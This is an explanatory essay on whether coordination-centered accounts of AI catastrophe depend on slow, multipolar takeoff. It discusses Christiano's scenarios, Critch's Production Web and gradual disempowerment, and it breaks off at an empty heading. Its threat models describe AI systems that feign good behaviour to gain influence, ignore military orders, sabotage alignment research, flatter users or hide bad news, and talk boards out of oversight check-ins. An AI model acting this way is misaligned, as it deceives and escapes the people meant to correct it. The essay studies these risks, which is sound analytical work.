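# Do Coordination-Centered Views of AI Risk Depend on Gradual Progress and Many Competing Developers?

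## What do coordination-centered views claim, and what do "gradual" and "multipolar" mean?

Coordination-centered views of AI risk hold that an AI catastrophe would come mainly from competition, incentives and failed cooperation among people, firms, states or AI systems. "Catastrophe" here means the worst outcomes, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. On these views, many fairly ordinary actors could cause a catastrophe by responding sensibly to one another, without any of them choosing it or being malicious or especially careless.

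The better-known worry is technical. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described intent alignment as an AI system trying to do what its operators want. People who see technical alignment as the main obstacle think that developers do not know how to reliably give very capable systems this property, and may not learn in time. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a version of this argument in six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The first is that by 2070 it will be feasible to build AI systems that beat the best humans at important tasks, make plans and understand how power works. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to use. The last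 three are that some of the flawed systems will be used and will seek power on a large scale, that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith first estimated the probability that all six are true at about 5%, and by May 2022 at more than 10%.

The premise about difficulty contains the technical claim. But the argument also includes incentives, and Carlsmith expects that some developers may cut back on safety to keep up with others. So the two camps consider many of the same factors but disagree about which matters most.

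People often suspect that coordination-centered views assume AI will improve over many years while many developers stay roughly level. Markets and arms races require time and multiple participants, and if one system went from ordinary to overwhelming in a month, it is hard to see how competition could still affect the outcome. Whether the suspicion is right depends on which story of structural failure one has in mind, and on what is meant by "gradual" and "multipolar", since people often use these terms differently.

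### Structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is a system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse is a person using a working system to cause harm, as when someone fakes a video to commit fraud. Both categories focus on the last link in the causal chain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a third perspective, structure, which covers how technology changes people's situation and how that situation in turn changes what they do with the technology.

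They distinguish structural risks from accidents and misuse by asking whether better behavior by any one agent would have made harm much less likely. In a typical accident or case of misuse it would have, but a structural risk stays about the same whichever single agent reforms. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope got so steep is more useful than asking what set it off.

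Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. The railways took decades to build, but the decisions they constrained took days, so how long a structure takes to form is a separate question from how quickly it can fail.

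Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the influence of structure on AI with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Early commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

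This was also an accident. The labels overlap, and much of the argument about them is about blame. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, noting that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Here, structural risk means risk that comes from how actors are placed relative to one another. This definition requires more than one actor, though they need not be AI developers or equally strong. It does not require change to be gradual.

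### The race account and the displacement account

Most structural accounts of AI risk fall into two families. In the race account, rivalry leads developers to cut back on safety before or while they build very powerful AI. Two newspapers chasing the same scoop face a similar problem. Each would rather spend another day checking the facts, but each knows the other may print tonight, so both print without checking further. They may then publish a false story even though both wanted to get it right.

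In the displacement account, competition replaces humans with AI across the economy and government until humans lose influence. For example, a supermarket chain that keeps all its cashiers has higher costs than one that replaces some with self-checkout machines, so chains cut cashiers, although no one decided that society should have fewer of them. The account extends this process to purchasing, then management, then lobbying and drafting regulations. Longer versions include the Production Web and gradual disempowerment.

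In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to identify what such stories have in common. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. If the people at the front swap places with the people at the back, the group still arrives. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one member. If competition to automate works like this, fixing or shutting down one company's AI will not stop the process, because another company will take the step instead.

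Critch also says outright that these processes can arise whatever the speed of the underlying agents, and so denies that the view needs a gradual takeoff. This is a claim about mechanism, and the restaurant example does not prove it, because friends on a walk have plenty of time to notice that someone is missing.

### Pace

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People have long discussed it as a choice between two scenarios. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) opens by contrasting "fast takeoff", a breakthrough within a small group, with a continuous and widely distributed acceleration. This contrast combines three separate assumptions about how long takeoff lasts, whether it includes sudden jumps, and how many actors are near the front. An argument may depend on only one of them.

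In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the pace of takeoff by how long it lasts. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano instead proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

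It is easy to misjudge how fast Christiano's "slow" is. At growth of 3% a year the world economy doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling may follow directly afterwards. A calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes the point sharper. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that

world output = human output + AI output,

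and suppose AI output triples every year. Set human output at 1. World output first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, since the total then rises from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, or next to nothing. So the total had already gone from about 1 to 2 over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in the human part makes it a full doubling. This takeoff counts as slow.

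If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only 0.5, and the total grows from 1.5 to 3. Over the preceding four years, the total had grown by about half, or somewhat more with ordinary growth. That is less than a doubling, so this takeoff counts as fast. Near the line between slow and fast, almost any parliament would feel overwhelmed by either kind of takeoff.

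Calendar time and economic growth can also give opposite answers about how fast AI is progressing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, note that capabilities might rise quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. World output would not reflect those gains while they were happening. They distinguish takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which existing capabilities transform the economy. The distinction matters a great deal for the displacement account, because a system kept inside a laboratory does not displace anyone outside it.

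Clock time is the more useful measure for a question about institutions and competition, with thresholds closer to the timescales of human affairs than Bostrom's. A gradual takeoff spreads over many years and has visible intermediate stages. A fast takeoff takes about a year or less. Takeoffs of intermediate length fit neither definition, and an author who calls a two-year takeoff "slow" may be using Christiano's sense. The research group AI Impacts points out that the criteria for saying takeoff has happened at all are usually vague.

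### Continuity

Continuous progress has no sudden jumps, but it can still be very fast. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the history of three technologies to distinguish continuity from speed. Guns improved continuously. Early ones were worse than crossbows, and later ones were better in some respects and worse in others. The pace of improvement rose sharply during the industrial revolution without a break in the trend. Powered flight arrived abruptly, partly because so few people were working on it and partly because there is not much between flying and not flying. Nuclear weapons also arrived abruptly, because the physics of a chain reaction requires many pieces to be in place at once, and a project that lacks one of them has no working bomb.

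According to the essay, AI will probably resemble guns more than bombs because it is valuable and many people are working on it, so somebody will probably build and sell the slightly worse version first. This is a reasonable default that allows for exceptions. Even if it is right, it gives little indication of how many months separate the slightly worse version from the next one.

The word "slow" has made this harder to see. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon complained that people had spent years using it to mean "smooth". In a smooth takeoff, early AI already helps to build better AI, so progress speeds up early. In a sharp one, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Raemon weakly expects the smooth path to reach very powerful AI sooner. If so, the absence of sudden jumps is a reason to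 expect less time for society to adapt, rather than decades.

Continuity does make warnings more likely, because if every dangerous system has a slightly weaker predecessor, people may see the weaker one misbehave first. Carlsmith doubts that this is enough, because recognizing a problem does not solve it, and because some developers may press on for profit or advantage even when everyone knows the risks. The second reason is a coordination problem.

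### Number of actors

A situation is multipolar when several actors have comparable power and unipolar when one dominates. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar scenario by its outcome: no single AI or agent takes over the world. Other writers use the term for the period before the outcome, when several laboratories or states are near the front of AI development. A race that starts with five contenders and ends with one ruler is multipolar only in the second sense.

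Bostrom's concept of a *decisive strategic advantage* links the two. He defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor can have this advantage without using it. It is doubtful that the United States had one in 1945, though people often cite it as an example. It had the world's only atom bombs, but it had just a few, and they might not have been enough to defeat a country that had just survived losing much of its army and territory. Being first to a new weapon therefore does not guarantee a decisive strategic advantage.

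People have one good reason to associate a fast takeoff with a single winner. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than humans at all intellectual work could design still better machines, which would start an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes this loop as one AI system creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on. When a rival is only a few months behind, such a loop makes a winner-take-all contest more likely, where the first to succeed gets nearly all of the benefit or power. Carlsmith likewise observes that when capabilities improve faster, a smaller lead in calendar time may give a larger absolute advantage.

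These claims describe causal tendencies, which may not hold. Carlsmith lists fast, discontinuous and concentrated takeoff as separate possibilities, along with an intelligence explosion and a single system improving itself. Takeoff can be fast without departing from earlier trends, putting anyone far ahead, or being driven by a feedback loop.

### Four combinations

Critch's essay has a table that crosses slow and fast takeoff with unipolar and multipolar takeoff. Critch filled in only the multipolar column and left the unipolar cells to other people. The version below adds an example to each unipolar cell. The slow example extends Zwetsloot and Dafoe's worry that AI may favor big companies and so produce monopolies. The fast example is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "FOOM" scenario, which Sarma and colleagues describe.

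| | Unipolar | Multipolar |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | One company's cost advantage compounds for fifteen years, until governments and former rivals all depend on it | The Production Web: automated firms outcompete human-run ones over a period of years, and humans lose control |
| **Fast takeoff** | FOOM: a single project's capabilities rapidly outpace the rest of the world | A flash war: two states rely on AI warning systems and all-out retaliation, and one false alarm starts a war that kills everyone |

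The table leaves out continuity, so the Production Web could arrive with or without jumps. A race that changes columns partway through doesn't fit easily either, but the table does show that "fast" and "unipolar" are separate conditions. Speed makes the flash war worse because a slower war would leave more chances for someone to make peace.

Choosing a column also doesn't settle how dangerous the future is. Carlsmith compares humanity's possible position with that of chimpanzees today, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human or institution rules it. Many misaligned AI systems competing with one another could leave humans in a similar position.

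### Where to locate a catastrophe

Suppose two people disagree about whether a catastrophe was a coordination failure or an alignment failure. They can make the disagreement more precise by asking whether the catastrophe would still have happened if the relevant actors had cooperated perfectly, and whether it would still have happened if every AI system had reliably tried to do what its operators wanted.

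In some stories, only intent alignment or only cooperation would have prevented the disaster. In one, a project with no rivals takes all the time it wants, but misunderstands its own system and loses control of it. Intent alignment would have prevented this, while better cooperation with others would have changed nothing. In the flash war, each warning system serves its own government, and one of them makes a mistake. Intent alignment does not prevent sensor errors, but states that trusted each other would not have threatened annihilation.

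Often, though, the answer to both questions is no. For example, a laboratory might skip its final round of tests because a competitor is about to launch, then release a system that turns out to have dangerous goals. Cooperation would have led the laboratory to run the tests and hold the system back, while reliable alignment would have prevented the dangerous goals in the first place. To use invented numbers, if rivalry leads to skipped tests half the time and an untested system is catastrophically misaligned 40% of the time, the risk is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Either perfect cooperation or reliable alignment would eliminate that risk. One person can therefore truthfully attribute all of it to competition while another attributes all of it to misalignment, and the two shares add up to twice the actual risk.

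Critch describes the Production Web both as the result of many agents each playing a part and as the result of competitive pressure that gradually excluded humans. Critch regards these descriptions as compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a body. But a reader who starts from alignment will ask why a company's software pursues production at all costs if it does what the shareholders want. One reviewer of Critch's essay agreed that structural problems are real and important, but still thought the essay drew attention away from the biggest problems, which concern agency.

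Both sides of the test have a weakness. "Perfect cooperation" assumes a great deal. If everyone cooperated perfectly, humanity could wait until alignment was solved, so nearly any story about misaligned AI would count as a coordination failure. "Reliable alignment" leaves open how large the "alignment tax" is, Carlsmith's term for the extra resources or lost capability that come with a safer method. If aligned systems are possible but the tax is high, competitors may choose not to use them, and then solving the technical problem does not by itself remove the danger. A fair use of the test has to specify how much cooperation and how large an alignment tax it assumes.

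### Two forms of the dependence claim

The claim that coordination-centered views depend on gradual progress and many competing developers has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, these views fail unless takeoff is both gradual and multipolar. If takeoff is fast, or if one actor pulls far ahead, competition and incentives are no longer the main source of danger. The main source is then presumably the alignment of the leading system or the intentions of whoever controls it.

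The weak form of the dependence claim is that only some of these accounts fail without gradual progress or many competing developers. For instance, the displacement account might require years for firms and governments to hand over their work to AI, while the race account requires rivals only until one of them wins.

One convincing story from any of the other three cells of the table would show that structural failure is possible there. Refuting the strong form takes more, because coordination-centered views are about where *most* of the danger lies. The surviving stories of structural failure would have to be likely enough to outweigh the purely technical ones under the same conditions.

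## How much time do the main stories of structural failure need?

The displacement account seems to need a gradual takeoff more than any other part of the coordination-centered view, because it describes firms and governments handing over their work to AI one step at a time. Three versions come up most often. The earliest is Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Critch's Production Web followed in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The broadest is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who also presented the argument at the machine learning conference ICML as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

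None of the main stories has a full timetable, so the best way to estimate how long they take is to look at what sets the pace of each step. A step needs calendar time if it takes months or years however fast AI systems think, usually because it has to wait for construction, training or elections. A step needs rivals if it would stall unless others stood to gain when someone refused to take it. These rivals are mostly firms and states that *use* AI. They could all buy it from the same supplier, so a story can need a lot of competition without needing more than one AI developer.

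### A whimper and a bang

Christiano's first scenario, "going out with a whimper", starts from the premise that trial and error works only when results can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work, but this method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes persuasion much easier but does less to improve this kind of help.

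Institutions therefore get very good at hitting targets that only stand in for what people want. A police force reduces the number of complaints, at first by doing its job better and eventually by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while people notice these problems and patch the rules. But society gets more complicated, until AI has to design the patches, and it again works toward something measurable. In the end, millions of systems pursuing simple goals resist any large reform. Christiano doubts there will be a clear moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

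A gap between measurable goals and real ones can arise quickly and without rivals. A single world government that judged its police by complaint figures would face this problem too. Handing institutions over to AI does take time, because people mostly come to trust a system after a run of good results. Competition matters later, when some states try to slow down and fall behind economically and militarily.

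In the second scenario, "going out with a bang", AI systems seek influence. Training tries a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence has a reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. Rewarding systems that seem nice may not help, since seeming nice then becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such systems, but he thinks it very plausible that it would by default.

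These systems mostly behave well while they depend on people's goodwill, apart from occasional scandals, such as an automated company that disappears with the money. Meanwhile, society automates more and more, until it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a few failures, which cause others. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

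In Christiano's story about influence-seeking AI, only the growing dependence on AI takes years. The collapse can be quick, and the influence-seeking comes out of training whether or not the developer has competitors. Christiano thinks the concern exists whether the reasoning happens in a single computer or across a whole economy, although an economy offers more openings. This story relies on competition less than any other displacement story does, which makes it a doubtful example of a coordination-centered view. Christiano also introduces both of his scenarios as the most important problems *if* people fail to solve intent alignment.

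In the 2021 interview with AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not take the work back. Once they have delegated it to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, the combined system is strong enough to stop them, and nearly all of the "people" doing anything would oppose the change. This argument depends on how much of the work AI does, and it applies equally whether the handover took two years or twenty.

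### The Production Web

Critch's first version begins with software that advises managers and ends up doing their jobs. Companies adopt it because those that don't fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading with one another, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company develops an AI engineer that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have no human workers. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace the money. Goods are so cheap that regulators see no harm to consumers, and so no grounds to act under competition law. By the time people agree that the companies are a threat, humans depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen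 until humans can no longer survive.

Two variations change who does what but end the same way. In one, AI replaces engineers before managers. In the other, banks automate to keep the companies' business, and governments demand more detailed reports. But some countries offer looser rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either loosen theirs or lose importance.

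Critch explains this with the idea of a robust agent-agnostic process, which reaches the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps, just as a group of friends can reach a restaurant no matter who walks in front. A control loop keeps such a process on course. In this case the loop is competitive pressure, because the first company to speed up any part of production that is still slow gains an advantage. If a law protects managers from automation, companies can still get ahead by automating engineers, so the law changes the order of the steps without removing the reward for taking the next one.

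This loop doesn't depend on how long a round of competition takes. Companies gain by being faster than their competitors, so if everyone becomes ten times faster, they still have just as much reason to automate. This is roughly why Critch holds that these processes can arise at any speed. Critch also wrote a version that plays out in a year or two.

This is a convincing account of the pressure, but pressure needs enough rounds to produce an outcome. In the slow versions, those rounds include winning over managers, opening mines and building factories, which don't become ten times faster just because software does. The Production Web could still happen if AI progress is fast, but only if nothing else decides the future before the factories are running.

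This story also depends on competition more than the other displacement stories do, because a company that owned the whole economy could keep its slow human managers indefinitely without losing customers.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond the economy. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well, and give two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems have never been able to run without people. An economy that needs workers has to keep them alive and trained, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers can't ignore them completely. The importance of this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen these systems without it.

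AI could remove society's dependence on people without any AI system seeking power. In the economy, AI would replace workers and then decision-makers. In culture, it would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and even provide companionship. Until now, a culture that left its members unable to work or feed themselves tended not to last. Once production no longer depends on people, ideas that are bad for them can spread without that check. In government, officials would rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, and human decisions would start to look like a source of delay or a security risk. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs.

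These changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which can make it harder for people to use the state to protect their place in the economy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), largely agrees with it but doubts that taxes matter so much. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people's power comes more from their ability to strike, rebel or not turn up to work, which automation also takes away.

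The faster AI revenue grows, the sooner a state comes to depend on it. Suppose a government collects 100 a year from taxes on human work and 5 from taxes on AI profits. AI revenue overtakes revenue from human work in a little over four years if it doubles every year, and in about 13 months if it doubles every three months. The constitution and the habits of officials would probably change more slowly than the budget, so after a fast takeoff a state might be able to ignore its citizens well before it starts to do so.

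Skills take even longer to lose. A country that stopped training engineers and doctors tomorrow would still have experienced ones for decades. People could forget how to run a power grid without AI in the long versions of the story, but they are very unlikely to do so during a year-long takeoff. They might lose the necessary staff, equipment and procedures much sooner.

### Which steps need time, and which need rivals

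The table sorts the main steps by these two conditions. "Helps" means that rivals speed up a step which could happen without them.

| Story | Step | Needs calendar time? | Needs rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whimper | AI gets better at measurable goals than at real ones | No | No |
| Whimper | Institutions hand over decisions because the figures look good | Yes, to build trust | Helps |
| Whimper | States that brake fall behind | Yes | Yes, other states |
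| Bang | Training produces influence-seeking systems | No | No |
| Bang | Society becomes unable to do without automation | Yes | Helps |
| Bang | A shock makes many systems fail together | No | No, though a war could be the shock |
| Production Web | Firms adopt AI managers and engineers | Yes | Yes, other firms |
| Production Web | Automated firms build mines, factories and robots | Yes | Helps |
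| Production Web | Deals become too fast for anyone to audit | No, once firms have automated | Yes, other firms |
| Production Web | Countries loosen their rules to attract firms | Yes, for legislation | Yes, other states |
| Gradual disempowerment | Human workers lose their economic value | Yes | Helps |
| Gradual disempowerment | The state comes to live on AI revenue | Yes, though less if growth is fast | No |
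| Gradual disempowerment | AI-made culture favors handing over control | Some | Helps |
| Gradual disempowerment | Human skills disappear | Yes, probably decades | No |

Calendar time appears in most rows, and none requires rival AI developers. A single developer could supply the systems for all four stories if it sold them to everyone. If it kept its best systems to itself, though, most of the steps would never begin.

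People who have estimated how long the whole process would take usually think in years. Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and AI, suggested that gradual disempowerment could take perhaps five to ten years. In early 2025 the AI researcher David Dalrymple estimated 10 to 20 years to human extinction, because robotics is hard, but only one to five years to an irrecoverable loss of control. These are informed guesses, not the results of a model. Dalrymple's distinction between extinction and loss of control matters because the slowest steps in the stories, such as using up the farmland, may come long after anyone can do anything about them. Mowshowitz also warns that "gradual" means only slower than a sudden takeover.

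### Would aligned AI prevent the loss?

The stories so far depend on the assumption that automation leaves people worse off. Christiano challenged this in the discussion under Critch's essay. If a company's AI tries to do what its shareholders want, the company will still automate, trade and produce as efficiently as any other, because competition rewards that. But competition doesn't determine what the company does with its profits. It can still pay them to the shareholders, or spend them on clean water if clean water is running out. Christiano therefore argued that Critch had assumed misaligned AI without saying so when he described companies that keep producing until their owners die.

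Critch replied that the loss happens in small steps. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly so that the board can check that it still does what they want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board cuts them, perhaps after the AI has warned against it. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they can't reach an agreement. Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree, and it drops a little each time. Small shortfalls can also compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

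Christiano saw this as a textbook case of *mis*alignment, not of aligned AI failing, because the system keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want. Another participant suggested that the disagreement was about how hard the check-ins are. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, skipping it looks like a failure to coordinate, but if it takes an effort comparable to training the system, the technical problem was never solved.

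Critch's mechanism may become stronger as takeoff gets faster, although one would expect the opposite from a story about slow displacement. Suppose a check-in takes two days and the AI works 100 times as fast as a person. In that time the AI could have done 200 days of human work, so a company gains much more by skipping the check-in than it would if the AI worked at human speed.

Christiano also tried to estimate how much ground people would lose by spending money on themselves. Suppose that on average people reinvest 99% of their income, while one small group reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, Christiano reckoned, the group's share of the world's wealth would have fallen by about half. This looks slightly too pessimistic. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the group's share is multiplied by

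10,000^(95/99 − 1) ≈ 0.69,

so the group loses about 31%. Growth on that scale takes roughly 13 doublings, which is more than 300 years at 3% a year, or 13 years if the economy doubles annually. Faster growth brings the loss forward without making it larger. Critch agreed that keeping humans alive costs very little in the long run, but worried about the early period, when a culture that cares only about efficiency could gain on others in steps too small to alarm anyone.

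The number of actors matters here too. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in the same discussion that a handful of governments could force a slowdown. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together accounted for more than $40 trillion of a world economy of over $130 trillion, and China for more than $14 trillion. If these governments had honest AI advisers, the advisers would tell them they were about to die, and there would be few enough parties to strike a deal. Critch was less hopeful. He put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other to extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

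Rohin Shah compared the Production Web with a later story in which Christiano blames bad alignment, and thought the two described much the same failure. Shah thought that bad coordination and bad alignment each make the story much more plausible, and that solving either would leave it not very plausible. Shah tentatively advised technical researchers to prioritize intent alignment.

A similar dispute arose over gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose their power this way, but asks how the few who own AI companies or run governments would lose theirs. He argues that if alignment were solved, these leaders would have honest superintelligent advisers and only a few others to negotiate with. He guesses that a complete loss of human power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration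 of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Kulveit answered that AI in government would serve the institution, which the people nominally in charge may not control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power through quiet drift, since Parliament's side beheaded one and overthrew another. The change also took several centuries, so the example is better evidence that rulers can lose control of an institution than that they can lose it within a takeoff.

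One of the paper's co-authors, replying to Mowshowitz's review, reduced the disagreement to whether collective action gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Several small states in an arms race might use AI diplomats to end it, or the diplomats might make threats and binding commitments that prevent a settlement, and nobody knows which would happen. Still, Christiano's objection seriously weakens the claim that competition alone explains the loss. The stories are much more convincing when competition pushes people to rely on AI that is only partly aligned.

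### Would a fast takeoff get there first?

Some authors assume an answer to this question. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Bales (2025) explores how harms from AI could combine into a catastrophe. The paper assumes at the outset that no single actor dominates the world, that humans and their institutions still hold power, and that change is slow enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools. Bales doesn't argue for these conditions, and offers the paper as a study of what happens if they hold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many agents.

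*What failure looks like* assumes that people have deployed AI broadly, which Christiano says becomes less likely the faster AI progresses. In a fast enough takeoff, the same basic problems would occur inside one AI laboratory. For example, AI systems doing research there might produce excellent test results that no human can properly check, while some of them quietly seek influence. But this version does little to support the coordination-centered view, because it keeps the poor measurements and the influence-seeking without the market that was supposed to make people give up control.

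So the objection is serious, but it works only if takeoff is early as well as fast, ending before displacement is far along. Suppose displacement takes seven years and takeoff takes one. If they start together, displacement is only one-seventh complete when takeoff ends. But firms can start replacing people long before AI reaches roughly human level. If displacement starts five years before takeoff, it is six-sevenths complete when takeoff ends, even if takeoff doesn't speed it up.

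Davidson gives a different reason to think that there will not be enough time for displacement. The story is most distinctive when AI is aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to look after people's interests, and it needs this to remain true for years. During those years, millions of superintelligent systems could be working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed, or over a century of thinking in each calendar year. If they are reasonably well aligned, they will probably make AI better aligned still, but if they sabotage the work, the danger is the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

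This is a good argument against long, slow displacement among superintelligent systems. It has less force before such systems exist, when firms are already automating with whatever AI they can buy. Davidson also allows that people might solve alignment and still choose AI that flatters them or hides bad news, if that is what sells, in which case more research wouldn't help.

A slower process gives machines more time to take over, but it also gives people more time to resist and stop them, which is awkward for the displacement account. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, and a society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have organized against technologies, reinterpreted them and fought over them. Davidson likewise expects people to understand these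 problems better as they appear, and to deal with them then.

The account has some answers. Christiano expects populist movements for reform but thinks they will mostly be badly aimed. Mowshowitz argues that if people can't agree to pause the *development* of AI, they will find it even harder to stop everyone from *using* it. That is plausible, although governments restrict the use of many profitable things, and mass unemployment would give voters a stronger motive than most to demand restrictions. Jedlička's historical parallels show that resistance is likely, but not whether it would succeed.

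### What displacement could do before takeoff

An unfinished displacement can still matter if it leaves society less able to cope with what comes next. In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (2025), Raymond Douglas and Owen Cotton-Barratt describe how a threat can grow by wearing down the defenses against it. Their example is a criminal organization that takes over a city by frightening witnesses and bribing the police. Each success makes the next one easier, so the organization never has to be stronger than the whole city at once. They think an AI takeover would probably also go through such a period, except in the most extreme cases of sudden self-improvement.

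Several early steps could do this kind of damage within a few years. Hospitals, banks and power companies might come to rely on AI and drop their manual alternatives, so that switching off a suspicious system would itself cause a disaster. AI companies might become so important to economic growth and tax revenue that governments hesitate to restrict them. Workers who have lost their bargaining power can't strike to force a change. And if people get most of their news from AI systems designed to keep them engaged, they may not agree that anything is wrong. But the loss of human skills and the exhaustion of natural resources would come too late to make much difference.

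Bales adds that separate harms can make one another worse. A cyberattack on hospitals is bad enough by itself, and the WannaCry attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Such an attack would be worse if many people had recently lost their jobs and false reports about who was responsible were spreading. In a footnote, Bales says that even a short period of human-led, comprehensible change might be important to get through well. Accounts of this type usually end with some critical event that a weakened society can't absorb, and the start of a fast takeoff could be that event.

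Displacement can also interfere with the technical work. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review warned against imagining that people will first solve alignment and then turn to disempowerment. The commenter argued that some people building AI already see themselves as fighting for their country against China and overestimate their personal control over the process. A developer who feels this way has less patience for safety work. Jedlička expects that the prospect of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI arrives. This conflict might leave governments too divided to act, or it might slow AI down and allow more time.

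Whether this supports a coordination-centered view depends on how much the damage raises the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast takeoff has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe for a healthy society and a 30% chance for a weakened one. Then a third of the weakened society's risk comes from the earlier damage. If the figures are 29% and 30%, displacement hardly matters, because a catastrophe in the weakened society would almost certainly have happened anyway.

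## Can structural failure happen at machine speed?

Competition works in rounds, in which a firm makes a move and its rivals see how it turned out, then copy it, counter it or lose business. In slow accounts of structural failure, pressure builds up over enough of these rounds to cause the failure, and the number of years this takes depends on how often the participants move. This is the best argument for Critch's claim that robust agent-agnostic processes can arise at any speed.

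Suppose a structural failure takes 100 rounds of strategy revision. Firms that revise once a quarter would take 25 years to reach it, while AI agents that revise once an hour would take a little over four days.

But a round includes the result as well as the move. An agent can change a price and see within the hour whether sales rose. It can redesign a factory just as quickly, but it learns very little until someone builds it. Suppose five of the 100 rounds each require a six-month wait for a new factory, one after another. The fast version then takes about two and a half years, nearly all of it waiting, and making the agents ten times faster would save less than four days.

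Selection can speed up too. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warn that natural selection among AI systems may favor selfish traits. Weak firms often last until they run out of money, but an owner of AI agents can delete the ones that perform badly and copy the best one in minutes.

The argument from rounds is strong for trading, negotiation, software, hacking and propaganda, where both the move and the result are digital. It is weak for construction and mining, and for anything that needs human consent, because boards, courts and voters take time to decide and people can read only so many contracts in a day. Unlike the physical steps, though, consent is something an actor may be able to skip if it can deceive or threaten people.

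### The flash economy

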